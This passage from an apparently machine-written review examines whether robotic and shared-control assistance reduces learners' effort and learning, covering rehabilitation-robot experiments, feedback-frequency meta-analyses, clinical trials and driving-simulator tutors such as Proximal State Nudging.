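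Slacking doesn't account for all of the energy saved. A walking robot steadies the trunk as well as the legs, so some muscles have less to do however hard the person tries. Energy use is also measured for the whole body, so it can't show which part of the work the robot has replaced. The arm experiment isolates slacking better because the same robot held the same arm in both conditions and only the decay term changed.

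Making a walking robot less rigid does not necessarily make people work harder. When researchers let people's legs stray further from the robot's set path, their steps varied more and they pushed against the machine less, but their heart rate and muscle activity did not rise significantly. They participated more actively when the robot also let them choose the timing of their steps. A robot that sets the timing itself will bring the leg forward even if the person makes no effort.

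### Effort falls when attention goes elsewhere

Even help that fades may let people slack. Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, used Pneu-WREX with the decay term switched on. People with a weak left arm after a stroke followed a target from side to side, and the robot settled into carrying about half of the arm's weight.

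The researchers then gave the participants a second task. Symbols appeared in the bottom corners of the screen, and they had to click a mouse with the other hand when they saw certain combinations of colour and position. The robot's share of the arm's weight rose by about 25 percentage points, cutting the patients' own share by about half, and their vertical error doubled.

The patients seem to have let the arm sink because their attention was on the second task. Nobody had told them to reduce their effort, and the task did not tire the arm. The robot stopped most of the fall, which removed a signal that might have drawn their attention back.

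A simple sound brought the patients' effort and accuracy nearly back to their earlier levels. The robot beeped faster as the hand moved further from the target. The patients still attended to the symbols, catching 63% of them with the sound and 65% without it. The sound also raised effort when there was no distraction, but in that case the tracking error did not change significantly.

Distraction had little effect on 13 healthy people, or on five stroke patients who used their stronger arm. Secoli and colleagues suggest that moving a weak arm takes more attention, which leaves less to spare. The comparison is rough because the healthy group had an average age of 27, against 56 for the patients, and the difference between the patients' weak and strong arms was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

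*Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* found no slacking in two stroke patients. As the previous section described, the help they received did not increase over five trials. The task may explain this result. The patients moved a handle in circles on a table, with a plate supporting the forearm, and the robot could make the movement smoother, faster or larger. Help with speed and size hardly ever switched on, because the researchers had set those targets only 10% above what each patient found comfortable.

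The remaining help was with smoothness. It sped the hand up and slowed it down about equally, so it added no energy on average. Both patients did at least as much mechanical work with the help as without it. The robot was steadying their movement and had no heavy load to take from them. This result is encouraging for that kind of help, but it is weak evidence of what the same two patients would have done if the robot had been lifting their arms.

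### The guidance hypothesis

Secoli and colleagues worry that patients might come to rely on the beeping and do worse in daily life without it. They suggest fading the sound or playing it only some of the time. Their worry is an instance of the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter put forward in a 1984 review of research on knowledge of results (information about how an attempt turned out).

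In a typical experiment, people practise a simple movement, such as sliding a lever to a hidden target. One group hears the result after every attempt, and another after only some attempts. Everyone then does a retention test with no feedback. The hypothesis predicts that the group that gets feedback every time will do better in practice but worse on the test.

Early results seemed to support it. In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report to the US Army on six experiments, Schmidt and Shapiro (1986) concluded that extra feedback during practice can make learners rely on it and keep them from learning features of the task that they will need later, when feedback is poor or absent, as in marksmanship.

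Feedback of this kind comes after the learner has made the movement alone, whereas physical guidance acts during it. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) had people practise moving to a target with either physical guidance or knowledge of results, given either frequently or progressively less often. The group given frequent physical guidance did worst on the retention test, and the two groups given frequent help of either kind were the least accurate on the transfer test.

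This experiment is closely relevant to assist-as-needed robots because it suggests that frequent physical guidance can harm learning and that fading the guidance helps. But it was small. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list it with 20 participants in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?* They calculated from its results that less frequent guidance had large effects, making performance worse during practice but improving retention.

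They also describe an experiment in which Goodwin and Meeuwsen taught golf putting using, in effect, an error band. One group learned the result of every putt, and another learned it only when the putt was more than 10% off the target distance. The first group putted best during practice, but the second did best on the later tests. The second group could still infer from hearing nothing that a putt was within 10%. They may have benefited from having less reason to adjust putts that were already close enough.

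### How strong is the effect?

Marschall and colleagues combined 40 studies that compared full with reduced feedback. The table gives their main results as differences between groups, in standard deviations. A positive number means that people with reduced feedback did better. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | During practice | Minutes later | At least a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
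| All studies | −0.21 | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.22 |
| Laboratory tasks only | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| More than 90 practice attempts | −0.26 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Lower-quality studies | −0.20 (not significant) | 0.39 | 0.27 (not significant) |

The effects in the top row change sign between practice and the later tests, as the hypothesis predicts. But they are small, and three more studies with no effect would bring the last figure below 0.2.

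Such studies probably exist. Marschall and colleagues had to leave many experiments out of the calculation because the published reports didn't include enough statistics, which often happens when a result is not significant. On tests at least a day later, 15 of the 25 included studies favoured reduced feedback, compared with only four of the 23 left out. They also point to a 1989 paper by Wulf and Schmidt that reported 23 results. Six were significant and one supported the reversal, and the paper's discussion relied on that one.

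The effect also seems to depend on the task. It appeared in artificial laboratory movements and after long practice, but not consistently in sports skills. Someone moving a lever towards a hidden target has only the reported result to go on, but a golfer can see where the ball went, so an instructor's report adds less and the golfer has less reason to depend on it.

Marschall and colleagues suggest that some of the reversals that do occur may reflect the temporary disruption of losing familiar feedback rather than a failure to learn.

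A newer and larger analysis is less favourable to the hypothesis. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of reduced feedback during practice, soon afterwards or after a delay, and no significant change between consecutive times. A pre-registered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, reached a similar result for the change between immediate and delayed tests.

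Feedback frequency may still make a difference despite these null results. McKay and colleagues found that the original experiments were far too small to detect effects of a plausible size, and that their results varied widely. The textbook principle may be true for some tasks and learners, but trainers can no longer confidently apply it to everyone.

In some cases, more feedback seems to help. Secoli and colleagues describe a study in which people with chronic stroke practised reaching while a sound indicated how far the hand had strayed from the ideal path. Their errors fell after training, while the errors of a group without the sound did not. In another study, a buzzing sound straightened the reaches of people with damage to the right side of the brain but made reaching worse for those with damage to the left. An injury can deprive people of information that healthy learners get from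 their own bodies, so a rule about feedback based on students moving levers may not apply to them.

The meta-analyses cover information given after an attempt, so the evidence on physical guidance is roughly unchanged: suggestive but thin. The same distinction applies to AI assistants. A program that comments on finished code resembles knowledge of results, while one that writes the code is closer to a robot that moves the arm. The doubts about feedback frequency therefore don't show that writing the code for someone is harmless to their learning.

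Letting learners ask for help might avoid giving them too much. In an experiment on a ski simulator, some people could use ski poles for support whenever they wanted, while each of the others got the poles on a schedule copied from someone in the first group. The two groups did equally well over two days of practice. On the third day, without poles, the people who had chosen when to use them made larger slalom movements. Both groups had received the same amount of help, so being able to choose when to get it seemed to matter.

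Beyond that result, the evidence for a benefit is weak. McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2021) analysed experiments on self-controlled practice and found strong signs that researchers had published mainly favourable results. After allowing for this, they estimated an average benefit of about 0.11 standard deviations, which they could not confidently distinguish from zero.

### Reducing errors or enlarging them

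People learn movements in large part from their errors, and guidance keeps those errors small. Some researchers have therefore tried error amplification, in which a robot makes the learner's errors larger. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer group it with resistance training as a way of making a task harder.

In one experiment, people practised tracing curves while a robot reduced their errors, enlarged them or did neither. The group with enlarged errors performed worst during practice, but its tracing was significantly more accurate on tests a day later.

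Error amplification suits some learners better than others. In 2010, Marie-Hélène Milot and colleagues had healthy people play a pinball-like computer game in which they flicked the wrist at the right moment to hit a ball towards a target. A robot sped up or slowed down the wrist to make timing errors larger for one group and smaller for the other. Both groups improved and could hit targets they had not practised. But among the more skilled players, those with enlarged errors learned more, while the less skilled seemed to learn more from guidance that reduced their errors.

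Guidance may help beginners because their errors are already large and hard to interpret, and it can show them what the right movement feels like. Skilled players already know how it feels, but they may not notice timing errors of a few hundredths of a second until something magnifies them. If this is right, a helper should guide beginners and later stop guiding them, or even make the task harder.

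The effect of guidance also depends on the task. Combining sound with physical guidance reduced early timing errors in musical rhythms by 18%, perhaps because a rhythm is hard to explain in any other way. In an experiment by Newell and Carlton, people learned to vary the pressure of a finger over time, and seeing a graph of the target helped only when the curve had an unfamiliar shape. In both cases, guidance helped when it gave people information they lacked. However, the early improvement in the rhythm task is not evidence of lasting skill. Enlarging errors is also a poor idea in tasks where errors can hurt someone, such as walking.

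The evidence on effort is more consistent than the evidence on learning. In experiments with arms and legs, after strokes and after spinal injuries, people did less when a robot could do the work, and researchers could measure the change as it happened. Lasting harm to learning appeared in some experiments but not others, depending on the task and the learner. The experiments on effort did not test what people could do later without the robot, so they can't show whether those who slacked most also learned least. To find out, Wolbrecht and colleagues proposed training two groups of patients with the same robot on the same movements, with help that faded quickly for one group and slowly for the other. The two groups would move equally accurately and differ only in effort.

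## Clinical trials that vary how much a robot helps

Most clinical trials of rehabilitation robots compare robot therapy with ordinary therapy, which makes the effect of the robot's help hard to isolate. Patients who train with a robot may also make more movements, practise different ones and play computer games that keep score, any of which could affect their recovery.

The average benefit of robot therapy as a whole is small. De Iaco and colleagues (2024) combined 90 randomized trials of arm robots, with about 2,500 people. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* reports that they found robot therapy raised Fugl-Meyer scores by about 2 points out of 66 but did not improve arm capacity, such as lifting and carrying objects or using the hand for fine work.

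Even this small benefit may come partly from the amount of practice. *Advances in Stroke Neurorehabilitation* describes a trial by Lo and colleagues in which robot therapy improved movement over 36 weeks more than standard care did, but not more than an intensive therapy programme. In another trial, Rodgers and colleagues found robot therapy no better than usual care.

*Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* (Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed randomized trials to isolate the effect of the robot's help. Both groups in a trial had to use a robot for the same time and with the same feedback, and differ mainly in whether, how much or in what way the robot helped. From 1,365 search results, the review included 13 trials with 369 people in total. Eleven trials involved stroke patients, one involved people with spinal cord injuries and one involved people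 with multiple sclerosis. The training was short, from 4.5 to 28 hours in total.

### The pooled result

Nine of the trials, with 272 stroke patients, provided Fugl-Meyer scores from before and immediately after training. Patients take this test without the robot, so it measures unassisted performance, but a score from the end of training is weak evidence of whether they retain any gains.

Choudhuri and colleagues combined the trials using the standardized mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average gains, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much gains varied from patient to patient. In a trial by Cho and Song (2019), for example, the two groups gained 4.0 and 2.0 points, and the standard deviation was about 2.6. Dividing the difference of 2.0 by 2.6 gives 0.77, which a correction for small samples lowers to 0.76.

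The pooled effect was 0.425 in favour of the experimental groups. If gains follow a bell curve, the average patient in an experimental group improved more than about 66% of the control group, where 50% would mean no difference. The size of the effect in Fugl-Meyer points depends on how much gains vary between patients. It would be about 1 point with the spread in Cho and Song's trial, and about 3 points with the wider spread in another of the nine trials.

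The 95% interval ran from −0.007 to 0.858, so the data are compatible with no benefit at all and with a large one. Choudhuri and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low, because the trials were small, their results disagreed, and patients or staff often knew which treatment they were getting. (Balasubramanian, who worked on both papers, had called the effect significant in the causal-model paper three months earlier. In the published review it narrowly misses the usual threshold.)

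### The trials behind the average

The table lists the nine trials by the size of their effect. All gains are in Fugl-Meyer points, with the experimental group first.

| Experimental group compared with control group | People | Gains | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand robot helps when brain activity shows an attempt to move, or regardless of it | 30 | 3.4 and 0.35 (54-point version) | 1.88 |
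| Hand robot helps in every session, or in half of them | 13 | 9.1 and 5.8 | 1.63 |
| Arm robot assists as needed, or guides constantly | 38 | 4.0 and 2.0 | 0.76 |
| Finger robot helps physically, or the game is made easier | 30 | 3.8 and 2.3 | 0.20 |
| Finger robot gives high help, or low help | 30 | 2.7 and 2.2 | 0.16 |
| Hand robot helps when brain activity shows an imagined movement, or at random | 74 | 4.7 and 2.7 | 0.10 |
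| Arm robot assists as needed, or gives no help | 19 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Finger robot helps, or gives no help | 19 | 5.1 and 5.7 | −0.10 |
| Arm robot helps actively, or only supports the arm's weight | 19 | 2.6 and 5.4 | −0.33 |

Cho and Song's trial is the most direct test of assist-as-needed against more rigid help. People with mild impairment after a stroke practiced reaching for targets in six directions, in 18 sessions over six weeks. The robot assisted half of them as needed and guided the other half constantly, though their arms were not wholly passive. The assist-as-needed group improved significantly more, both in impairment and in what they could do with the arm. This is encouraging, but it is one trial with 19 people in each group.

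A similar comparison in people with spinal cord injuries found no clear difference. Frullo, Elinger and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Assist-As-Needed Upper Extremity Robotic Therapy after Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury*, trained patients' elbows and wrists in ten 90-minute sessions. In the control group, patients had to push hard enough to trigger the robot and could then let it carry them to the target. In the other group, the robot adjusted its help after each task and gave patients less time to reach the target once they could keep ahead of the planned movement.

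Fourteen people completed the training. On the main measure, the Action Research Arm Test, neither group improved significantly, and the groups did not differ significantly up to two months later. By then, the assist-as-needed group had gained an average of 4.3 points and the other group about one. Both gains were below the 5.7 points that count as a meaningful improvement after a stroke. Frullo and colleagues had calculated that they needed 20 people to complete the trial to detect a 3-point difference, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

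They also tested people's movements before each session with the robot's motors off. Only the assist-as-needed group's side-to-side wrist movements became significantly smoother and steadier. The groups did not differ significantly at the other three joints.

In *Robotic Assistance for Training Finger Movement Using a Hebbian Model*, Rowe, Chan and colleagues (2017) varied only how much a robot helped. Thirty people with chronic stroke practised finger movements for nine hours over three weeks. The robot helped one group enough to succeed on 82% of attempts and the other enough to succeed on 55%. The number and size of the movements, and the effort people put into them, were kept the same in both groups. The groups gained 2.7 and 2.2 points respectively on the Fugl-Meyer assessment, which was not a significant difference. High help did raise motivation, and its advantages appeared mainly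 in people with more severe finger impairment.

In the trial with the second-largest effect, Takahashi and colleagues used HWARD, the hand robot that waits before it helps. One group had its help in all 15 sessions. The other wore the robot without help for the first half of the training and with help for the second half. The group with help throughout gained 9.1 points, and the other gained 5.8.

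However, the two groups were quite different to begin with. *The effects of error-augmentation versus error-reduction paradigms in robotic therapy* (Liu, Li and Lamontagne, 2018) reports an average starting score of 40.4 for the group with more help and 49.5 for the other. People in the group with more help had also had their strokes more recently, on average 14 months earlier rather than 58. That group therefore had more room to improve and perhaps better prospects. With only seven people in one group and six in the other, randomization can't be relied on to even out such differences.

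A game can also become easier without the robot moving the hand. Farrens, Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored robotic training improves hand function and proprioceptive processing in stroke survivors*, tested this approach, which they call virtual assistance. The screen exaggerated the patient's finger movements, and the game adjusted its speed and the accuracy it required. Physical help reduced impairment more, by 3.8 points versus 2.3, but the difference was not significant. According to Choudhuri and colleagues, the virtual group's hand function improved significantly.

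### What the average mixes together

A positive effect favours different things in different trials, so the pooled effect does not show that more help is better. In Cho and Song's trial, the experimental group had more selective help and the control group had constant guidance. The two trials that used brain signals examined whether the robot's timing matched the patient's intention.

Only six of the nine trials compared more physical help with less or none. Pooling these six by the same method gives an effect of about 0.15, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.55. Without Takahashi and colleagues' trial of 13 people, the effect is 0.03. These trials give little reason to think that extra physical help either reduces impairment or does harm.

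Timing a robot's help to a patient's attempts to move looks more promising in one trial than in the other. Among 30 people with severe impairment, the group whose robot responded to their attempts gained 3.4 points, while the group whose robot moved regardless of them gained 0.35. The standardized effect was 1.88, but it depends on a surprisingly narrow spread of gains in the first group, 0.56 points against 2.24 in the second. With a spread of 2.24 in both groups, the effect would have been about 1.3. A larger trial by Frolov and colleagues (2017), with 74 people, found no significant difference between a robot that responded to imagined movements and one that moved at random.

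Of the four trials excluded from the pool because they lacked suitable Fugl-Meyer scores, one tested fading. Ellis, Sukal-Moulton and Dewald (2009) trained 14 people with chronic stroke to reach while a robot supported the arm. The support changed progressively over eight weeks for one group and always carried the arm's full weight for the other. The progressive group gained more in strength, speed and the area they could reach. This is good evidence for withdrawing support in that task, though each group had only seven people.

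The review's other main limit is that it excluded trials in which one group would have had to try harder than the other. Choudhuri and colleagues wanted to measure the help alone, so they rejected two trials that compared active with passive training, three that compared assistance with resistance, and two that enlarged errors. This was reasonable for their question, but slacking is supposed to do harm by reducing effort, so a review that holds effort constant cannot test for that harm.

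Even after the exclusions, effort probably differed between groups in at least two of the remaining trials. People in Frullo and colleagues' control group did not control the movement after triggering it, and people in Ellis and colleagues' progressive group had to lift more of the arm's weight. Two reviewers had to judge each case from the published description, which often left out details such as the robot's force and how it changed.

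### Does slacking reduce recovery?

Trials of passive movement test the extreme case, in which the patient does none of the work. Hu and colleagues (2009) compared a passive wrist device with a robot that responded to activity in the patient's muscles. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* (Casadio, Tamagnone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the passive group recovered less. Hu's trial was one of the trials that the 2026 review excluded. *Robot-Assisted Therapy in Upper Extremity Hemiparesis* describes another trial, in which Lynch and colleagues found that many repetitions on a machine that moved the limb continuously gave no advantage over a small amount of usual care.

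These results make it likely that some effort is necessary, but they don't show how much recovery a patient loses by doing, say, half of the lifting instead of three quarters. Casadio and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had directly tested the slacking hypothesis in a clinical trial.

The closest evidence comes from a mathematical model. Casadio and Sanguineti (2012), in *Learning, retention and slacking*, fitted it to records of nine people with chronic stroke who practised extending the arm with a robot in ten sessions. The model describes how the patient's own contribution, u, changes from one attempt to the next. In simplified form,

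next u = a × u + b × d − s × R

Here, a is the fraction of the contribution that the patient retains, d is a signal of how well the attempt went, and b measures how strongly the patient learns from that signal. R is the robot's helping force, and s measures how much the patient slacks, meaning how much their contribution falls in response to that force.

Emken and colleagues' model of the walker had a single forgetting factor for the loss of force between steps, but Casadio and Sanguineti distinguish two possible reasons for the loss. A patient may fail to retain what the last attempt taught, or may retain it but relax because the robot is helping. Less help would be a sensible remedy for a patient who relaxes but might do little for one who forgets.

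Patients with larger estimates of s gained fewer Fugl-Meyer points. This is a correlation among nine people, and it doesn't show that slacking caused the smaller gains. Fatigue, for example, could have made a patient both rely more on the robot and recover less. The estimates of s are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers inferred them from changes in performance and did not measure effort directly.

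Casadio and colleagues themselves give slacking a smaller role in explaining their results. Only the least impaired patients showed a significant slacking effect. The retention rate, a, was the best predictor of long-term outcome, and it correlated with the change in Fugl-Meyer score over the three months after training ended. Among severely impaired patients, recovery was greater when the success signal was stronger. These patients may need help to succeed often enough to learn, even if the help also lets them do less.

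### Robots and therapists in walking therapy

A trial of a walking robot also hints that slacking matters. In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer writes that he knows of only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the therapy it was compared with. One tested passive wrist movement. The other tested an early version of the Lokomat, a robot that moves the legs on a treadmill, and the researchers had taken no active steps to prevent slacking. The Lokomat result fits the laboratory finding that people use less energy in a walking robot than with a therapist, but slacking may again be only part of the explanation.

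A newer trial found no such disadvantage. In *Robot-assisted gait training in people with subacute and chronic stroke*, Stampfer-Kountchev, Mildner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 100 people to physiotherapy alone or to physiotherapy combined with training on a walking robot. The robot moved their feet on motorized plates and supported part of their weight. Both programmes lasted four weeks and took the same amount of time. Both groups improved in walking and basic daily activities, with no clear difference between them, but the robot group reported a larger improvement in their health.

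Both programmes in effect assisted as needed. Physiotherapists supported the weak knee and gradually reduced their help as the patient improved. With the robot, they used a passive mode only when patients could not step or contribute enough, and switched to an assistive mode once patients took an active part. In both groups, therapists asked patients every 7 to 10 minutes how hard they were working and aimed for the same moderate range of effort. These precautions may explain why patients who trained with the robot did no worse, although the trial did not test them separately.

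The walking scale may also have hidden a difference between the programmes. It runs from 0 to 5, and the typical participant with a recent stroke started at 4, so many people could gain only one point. The result suggests that neither programme has a large advantage, but it doesn't prove that they are equally good.

### How help could work in both directions

Balasubramanian's causal model suggests why more help might do little on average. The model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It starts with features of the therapy, such as the task and the amount of help, and ends with the patient's improvement. Experiments support some of the arrows, and others are guesses for researchers to test.

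Help makes a task less challenging, and people tend to be most motivated by a moderate challenge. A patient who fails nearly every time may therefore become more motivated when the robot makes success possible, while one who already succeeds may get bored and make less effort. Balasubramanian attributes slacking to this boredom.

Help can also raise motivation directly. In earlier experiments, people reported more motivation with robotic help than without it, even after researchers controlled for participants' success rates. A robot can also move the limb further and faster than the patient could alone, which sends more signals about the movement to the brain. If those signals arrive while the patient is trying to move, they may strengthen the connections involved.

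Rowe and colleagues' trial offers some support for this sensory route, since people with poor proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, benefited less from the training. But people with poor and good proprioception differ in other ways too, so the model's links from help to sensation and from sensation to improvement remain hypotheses.

In the model, help can affect effort only through motivation. Yet Reinkensmeyer describes slacking as automatic, and in Secoli and colleagues' experiment a distracting task made patients do less. A patient could presumably be well motivated and still let the robot do the work. If so, therapists would have to measure effort as well as motivation to detect slacking.

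The model also treats the amount of help as fixed during a period of training. With an assist-as-needed controller, though, help and effort keep affecting each other. Because the diagram's arrows never form a loop, it would have to represent each attempt or session separately to show this.

Even so, the model is a reason to expect that the best amount of help depends on the patient. Takebayashi, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the robotic-assistance level on upper extremity function in stroke patients*, looked for this pattern in 30 people who had trained with an arm robot for six weeks, beginning one to two months after a stroke. They grouped the patients by how much help they had used and by whether their starting score was below 30.

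| Starting Fugl-Meyer score | Average gain with more help | Average gain with less help |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 12.7 points (12 people) | 8.0 points (5 people) |
| 30 or above | 3.8 points (5 people) | 9.3 points (8 people) |

More severely impaired people improved more when the robot helped more, while less impaired people improved more when it helped less. This pattern was not statistically significant on the full Fugl-Meyer test (p = 0.10), but it was significant on the shoulder and elbow part of the test and on two measures of arm function.

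Choudhuri and colleagues left the study out because these people were not randomly assigned to high or low help. The robot's records show which settings each person used, and people who were recovering well may have moved on to settings with less help. So among the less impaired, less help could be a result of good recovery as much as a cause of it. That explanation fits the severely impaired less well, since they gained more with more help, but only five of them had used less help.

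## Driving experiments with assistance planned for learning

Some newer systems that teach people to drive plan their help using an estimate of what the learner could gain, which Emken and colleagues' treadmill rule did not do. Researchers can test these systems safely in simulators by randomly assigning people to different kinds of help and then having everyone drive without help.

### Blended control and misplaced credit

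Most of these systems start from blended shared control, which mixes the learner's action with that of an expert program:

combined action = α × expert's action + (1 − α) × learner's action

The weight α runs from 0, where the learner has full control, to 1, where the program does. Suppose α is 0.8, and a learner turns the wheel 10 degrees to the left on a bend where the program would turn it 5 degrees to the right. The car receives 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10, or 2 degrees to the right, so it turns in the correct direction despite the learner's mistake.

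A driver who doesn't notice a correction may conclude that her steering was good. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason useful help often fails to teach. Two experiments with simpler tasks make the idea plausible.

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had 17 students use two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In half the trials, the computer ignored many of the key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. The students finished sooner and felt more in control in these trials. The difference appeared only when the dot took 0.4 seconds or more to respond, which made it hard to match key presses with results.

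Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked people to follow a moving target with a joystick while a computer removed part of their error. Removing 80% of the error is mathematically equivalent to blending with an α of 0.8. Participants' sense of control rose with moderate help and began to decline only when the computer removed more than 90% of the error. They didn't know about the help, but Ueda and colleagues cite another experiment in which people felt more in control even after being told about it. These experiments don't show that misplaced credit reduces learning, because they measured only how people felt and performed with the help on.

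In haptic shared control, the driver and the program turn the same steering wheel, and each can push against the other. The driver can feel the program's corrections, which may make them easier to notice. *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this arrangement to teach racing in a simulator. At the highest level of help, the wheel cancels the driver's force and the program steers alone. As the driver improves, the cancelling fades first, then the program's steering force weakens, and finally the natural feel of the road returns. People who trained this way became better and more consistent drivers than people who practised alone or with full help. The program controlled the car's speed throughout, so the result applies only to steering.

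### Overriding only serious mistakes

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Bragg and Brunskill (2020) use the term "learning-compatible performance support" for help that also promotes learning or maintains skill. Their method leaves the learner's action alone unless it is much worse than the expert's.

The program compares the two actions by estimating each one's Q-value, the total reward that would follow if everything after the action went as well as possible. If the gap between the Q-values is below a threshold, the learner's action goes ahead. Above the threshold, the program may substitute the expert's action, and it is more likely to do so when the gap is larger.

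Suppose the threshold in a flight simulator is 10 points. A pilot who raises the nose slightly late loses 4 points, lands with a bump and can learn from it. If he is about to stall, which would lose him 60 points, the program will probably take over. The threshold works like an error band, except that errors are measured by their consequences. The same small steering error may matter much more beside a cliff than on an open road.

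The method needs good Q-values for every action the learner might take. A program can learn these in a simple simulated game, but they are much harder to get for a car on a race track. Srivastava and colleagues add that the method assumes a learner who improves by updating Q-values, which may be a poor description of how people learn.

### Finding out what a learner is ready for

A learner's own driving can also show where help would be useful. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a "zone of proximal development", the gap between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this gap in a racing system called Z-COACH.

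Each novice drove laps alone and then with help. The program measured how closely their steering, braking and throttle use each matched an expert's, and chose the skill that improved most with help. The novice then practised with full control of that skill, while the program helped strongly with the other two.

To check the measurement, the researchers paid a professional racing coach to watch videos of 20 learners and rank the three skills in the order he would teach them. The program's rankings agreed with the coach's more than 90% of the time when the help was strong (α = 0.8). They agreed less often when the help was very weak (α = 0.05), and least often when the program ignored how people drove with help.

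Another 30 people practised for five minutes, either with Z-COACH or alone. Average lap times fell by 29 seconds with Z-COACH and by 11 seconds without it. This is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show that choosing the right skill made the difference, because no group received the same kind of help with a randomly chosen skill.

### How Proximal State Nudging plans its help

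Proximal State Nudging, which came from an overlapping group of researchers, makes the same comparison for particular situations. In racing, a situation is the car's position, angle and speed. The program estimates its "learnability", φ, as

φ = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. An easy situation gets a low score because the learner does well there anyway. Srivastava and colleagues expect a hopelessly hard one to get a low score too, because the learner will do badly with or without help.

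The program then looks a short way ahead, considers several paths the car could take, and gives each a score:

path score = w₁ × average φ along the path + w₂ × task reward

The researchers set both weights to 0.5. Suppose one path has an average φ of 0.70 and a task reward of 0.50, and another has 0.20 and 0.90. Their scores are 0.60 and 0.55, so the program guides the learner along the first path, although the second would give a better lap. If w₂ were large enough, the program would choose the second.

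The last step reduces help in learnable situations so that learners can see the results of their own actions. The weight on the expert's action becomes α(1 − φ). If α is 0.8, the weight is 0.20 in a situation where φ is 0.75, so the learner does most of the driving. Where φ is 0.10, the weight is 0.72.

Proximal State Nudging helps least where help would improve performance most, on the theory that the learner has the most to gain there. This is almost the reverse of a rehabilitation robot that helps more when errors grow. Proximal State Nudging also varies its help by stretch of road, whereas a robot's forgetting factor reduces help over successive attempts.

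Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method in LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, on simulated learners that improved through reinforcement learning. After 300 attempts, learners trained with Proximal State Nudging landed more successfully on their own than those trained with blended control, with Bragg and Brunskill's method or with no help. They also crashed far less during training than those that had no help.

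### The racing and parking studies

The researchers then ran two studies with 30 people each, mostly university students. In each, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary blended control at an α of 0.8, and ten alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practice, and the researchers measured learning as the change between those two tests.

In the racing study, people drove two laps of a two-mile track before practice, two during it and two after it. In the parking study, they tried to park in a 13-metre gap between two cars as quickly as they could without hitting anything. They made two attempts before practice, four during it and four after it. Two of the final four attempts started from the same angle as before, and the other two started from a new angle to test transfer.

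| Proximal State Nudging compared with | Racing | Parking |
|---|---|---|
| Blended control, learning | About 5 times the gain in lap time | Over 7 times the gain from the unfamiliar angle |
| Practising alone, learning | Smaller gain in lap time, larger gains in smoothness and similarity to an expert | Larger gains, clearest from the unfamiliar angle |
| Blended control, collisions in practice | Similarly few | More |
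| Practising alone, collisions in practice | Fewer than half as many | Fewer than 60% as many |

In both studies, people who practised with Proximal State Nudging learned more than those who used blended control, and had fewer collisions than those who practised alone. This supports the idea that a helper can reduce accidents without preventing people from learning.

The fivefold and sevenfold differences may be less impressive than they sound. If people gain almost nothing from blended control, even a modest gain will be several times as large. A near-zero gain is more likely at the unfamiliar parking angle, because the researchers compared those attempts with earlier ones from a familiar angle. If the new angle was harder, it would reduce every group's measured gain and could leave the blended group's close to zero.

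The racing result is also less favourable when judged by lap time. People who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more than those who had Proximal State Nudging. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the people who practised alone concentrated on speed and neglected smooth driving. That may be so, but everyone was told to finish the lap as quickly as possible. A racing school that used a simulator, where collisions do no damage, might reasonably prefer to let its students practise alone.

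The compromise was different in parking, where blended control was significantly safer during practice and Proximal State Nudging gave up some safety for more learning. That might be a poor trade in a real car park. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, rejects error amplification for everyday driving on similar grounds. Drivers learn on the road, where they can't fail as safely as a patient can in a therapy session. The same objection could apply to guiding drivers towards more difficult situations.

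Srivastava and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, these are the first human studies of a shared-control planner that takes learning into account. The broader idea is older, as Wada had already presented reverse parking with help through the steering wheel as a case in which drivers performed better with the help and were more skilled after it ended.

Each session lasted about an hour, and neither study tested retention on a later day. Other forms of shared control have done well on longer tests. In *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (2019), Fitzsimons and colleagues trained people with a controller that rejected some of their actions. They performed better than a control group in the same session, and the benefit remained a week later. It is unknown whether the gains from Proximal State Nudging would last as long.

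Some tasks are too hard for beginners to practise alone. *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (2019) reports that in one simulated environment, nobody who began without help succeeded even once. People who began with help did better when it was removed, but they had also spent longer on the task by then, so the help alone doesn't explain their better performance.

### Does learnability predict learning?

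Proximal State Nudging chooses different paths from blended control and also gives less help, so the people who used it may have learned more just because they did more of the driving. The LunarLander test makes this a serious possibility. The researchers set α to only 0.1 in that test because higher values made the simulated learners worse on their own without improving their assisted performance. Another blended-control group, given the same average amount of help as the Proximal State Nudging group, would have shown whether the choice of paths mattered.

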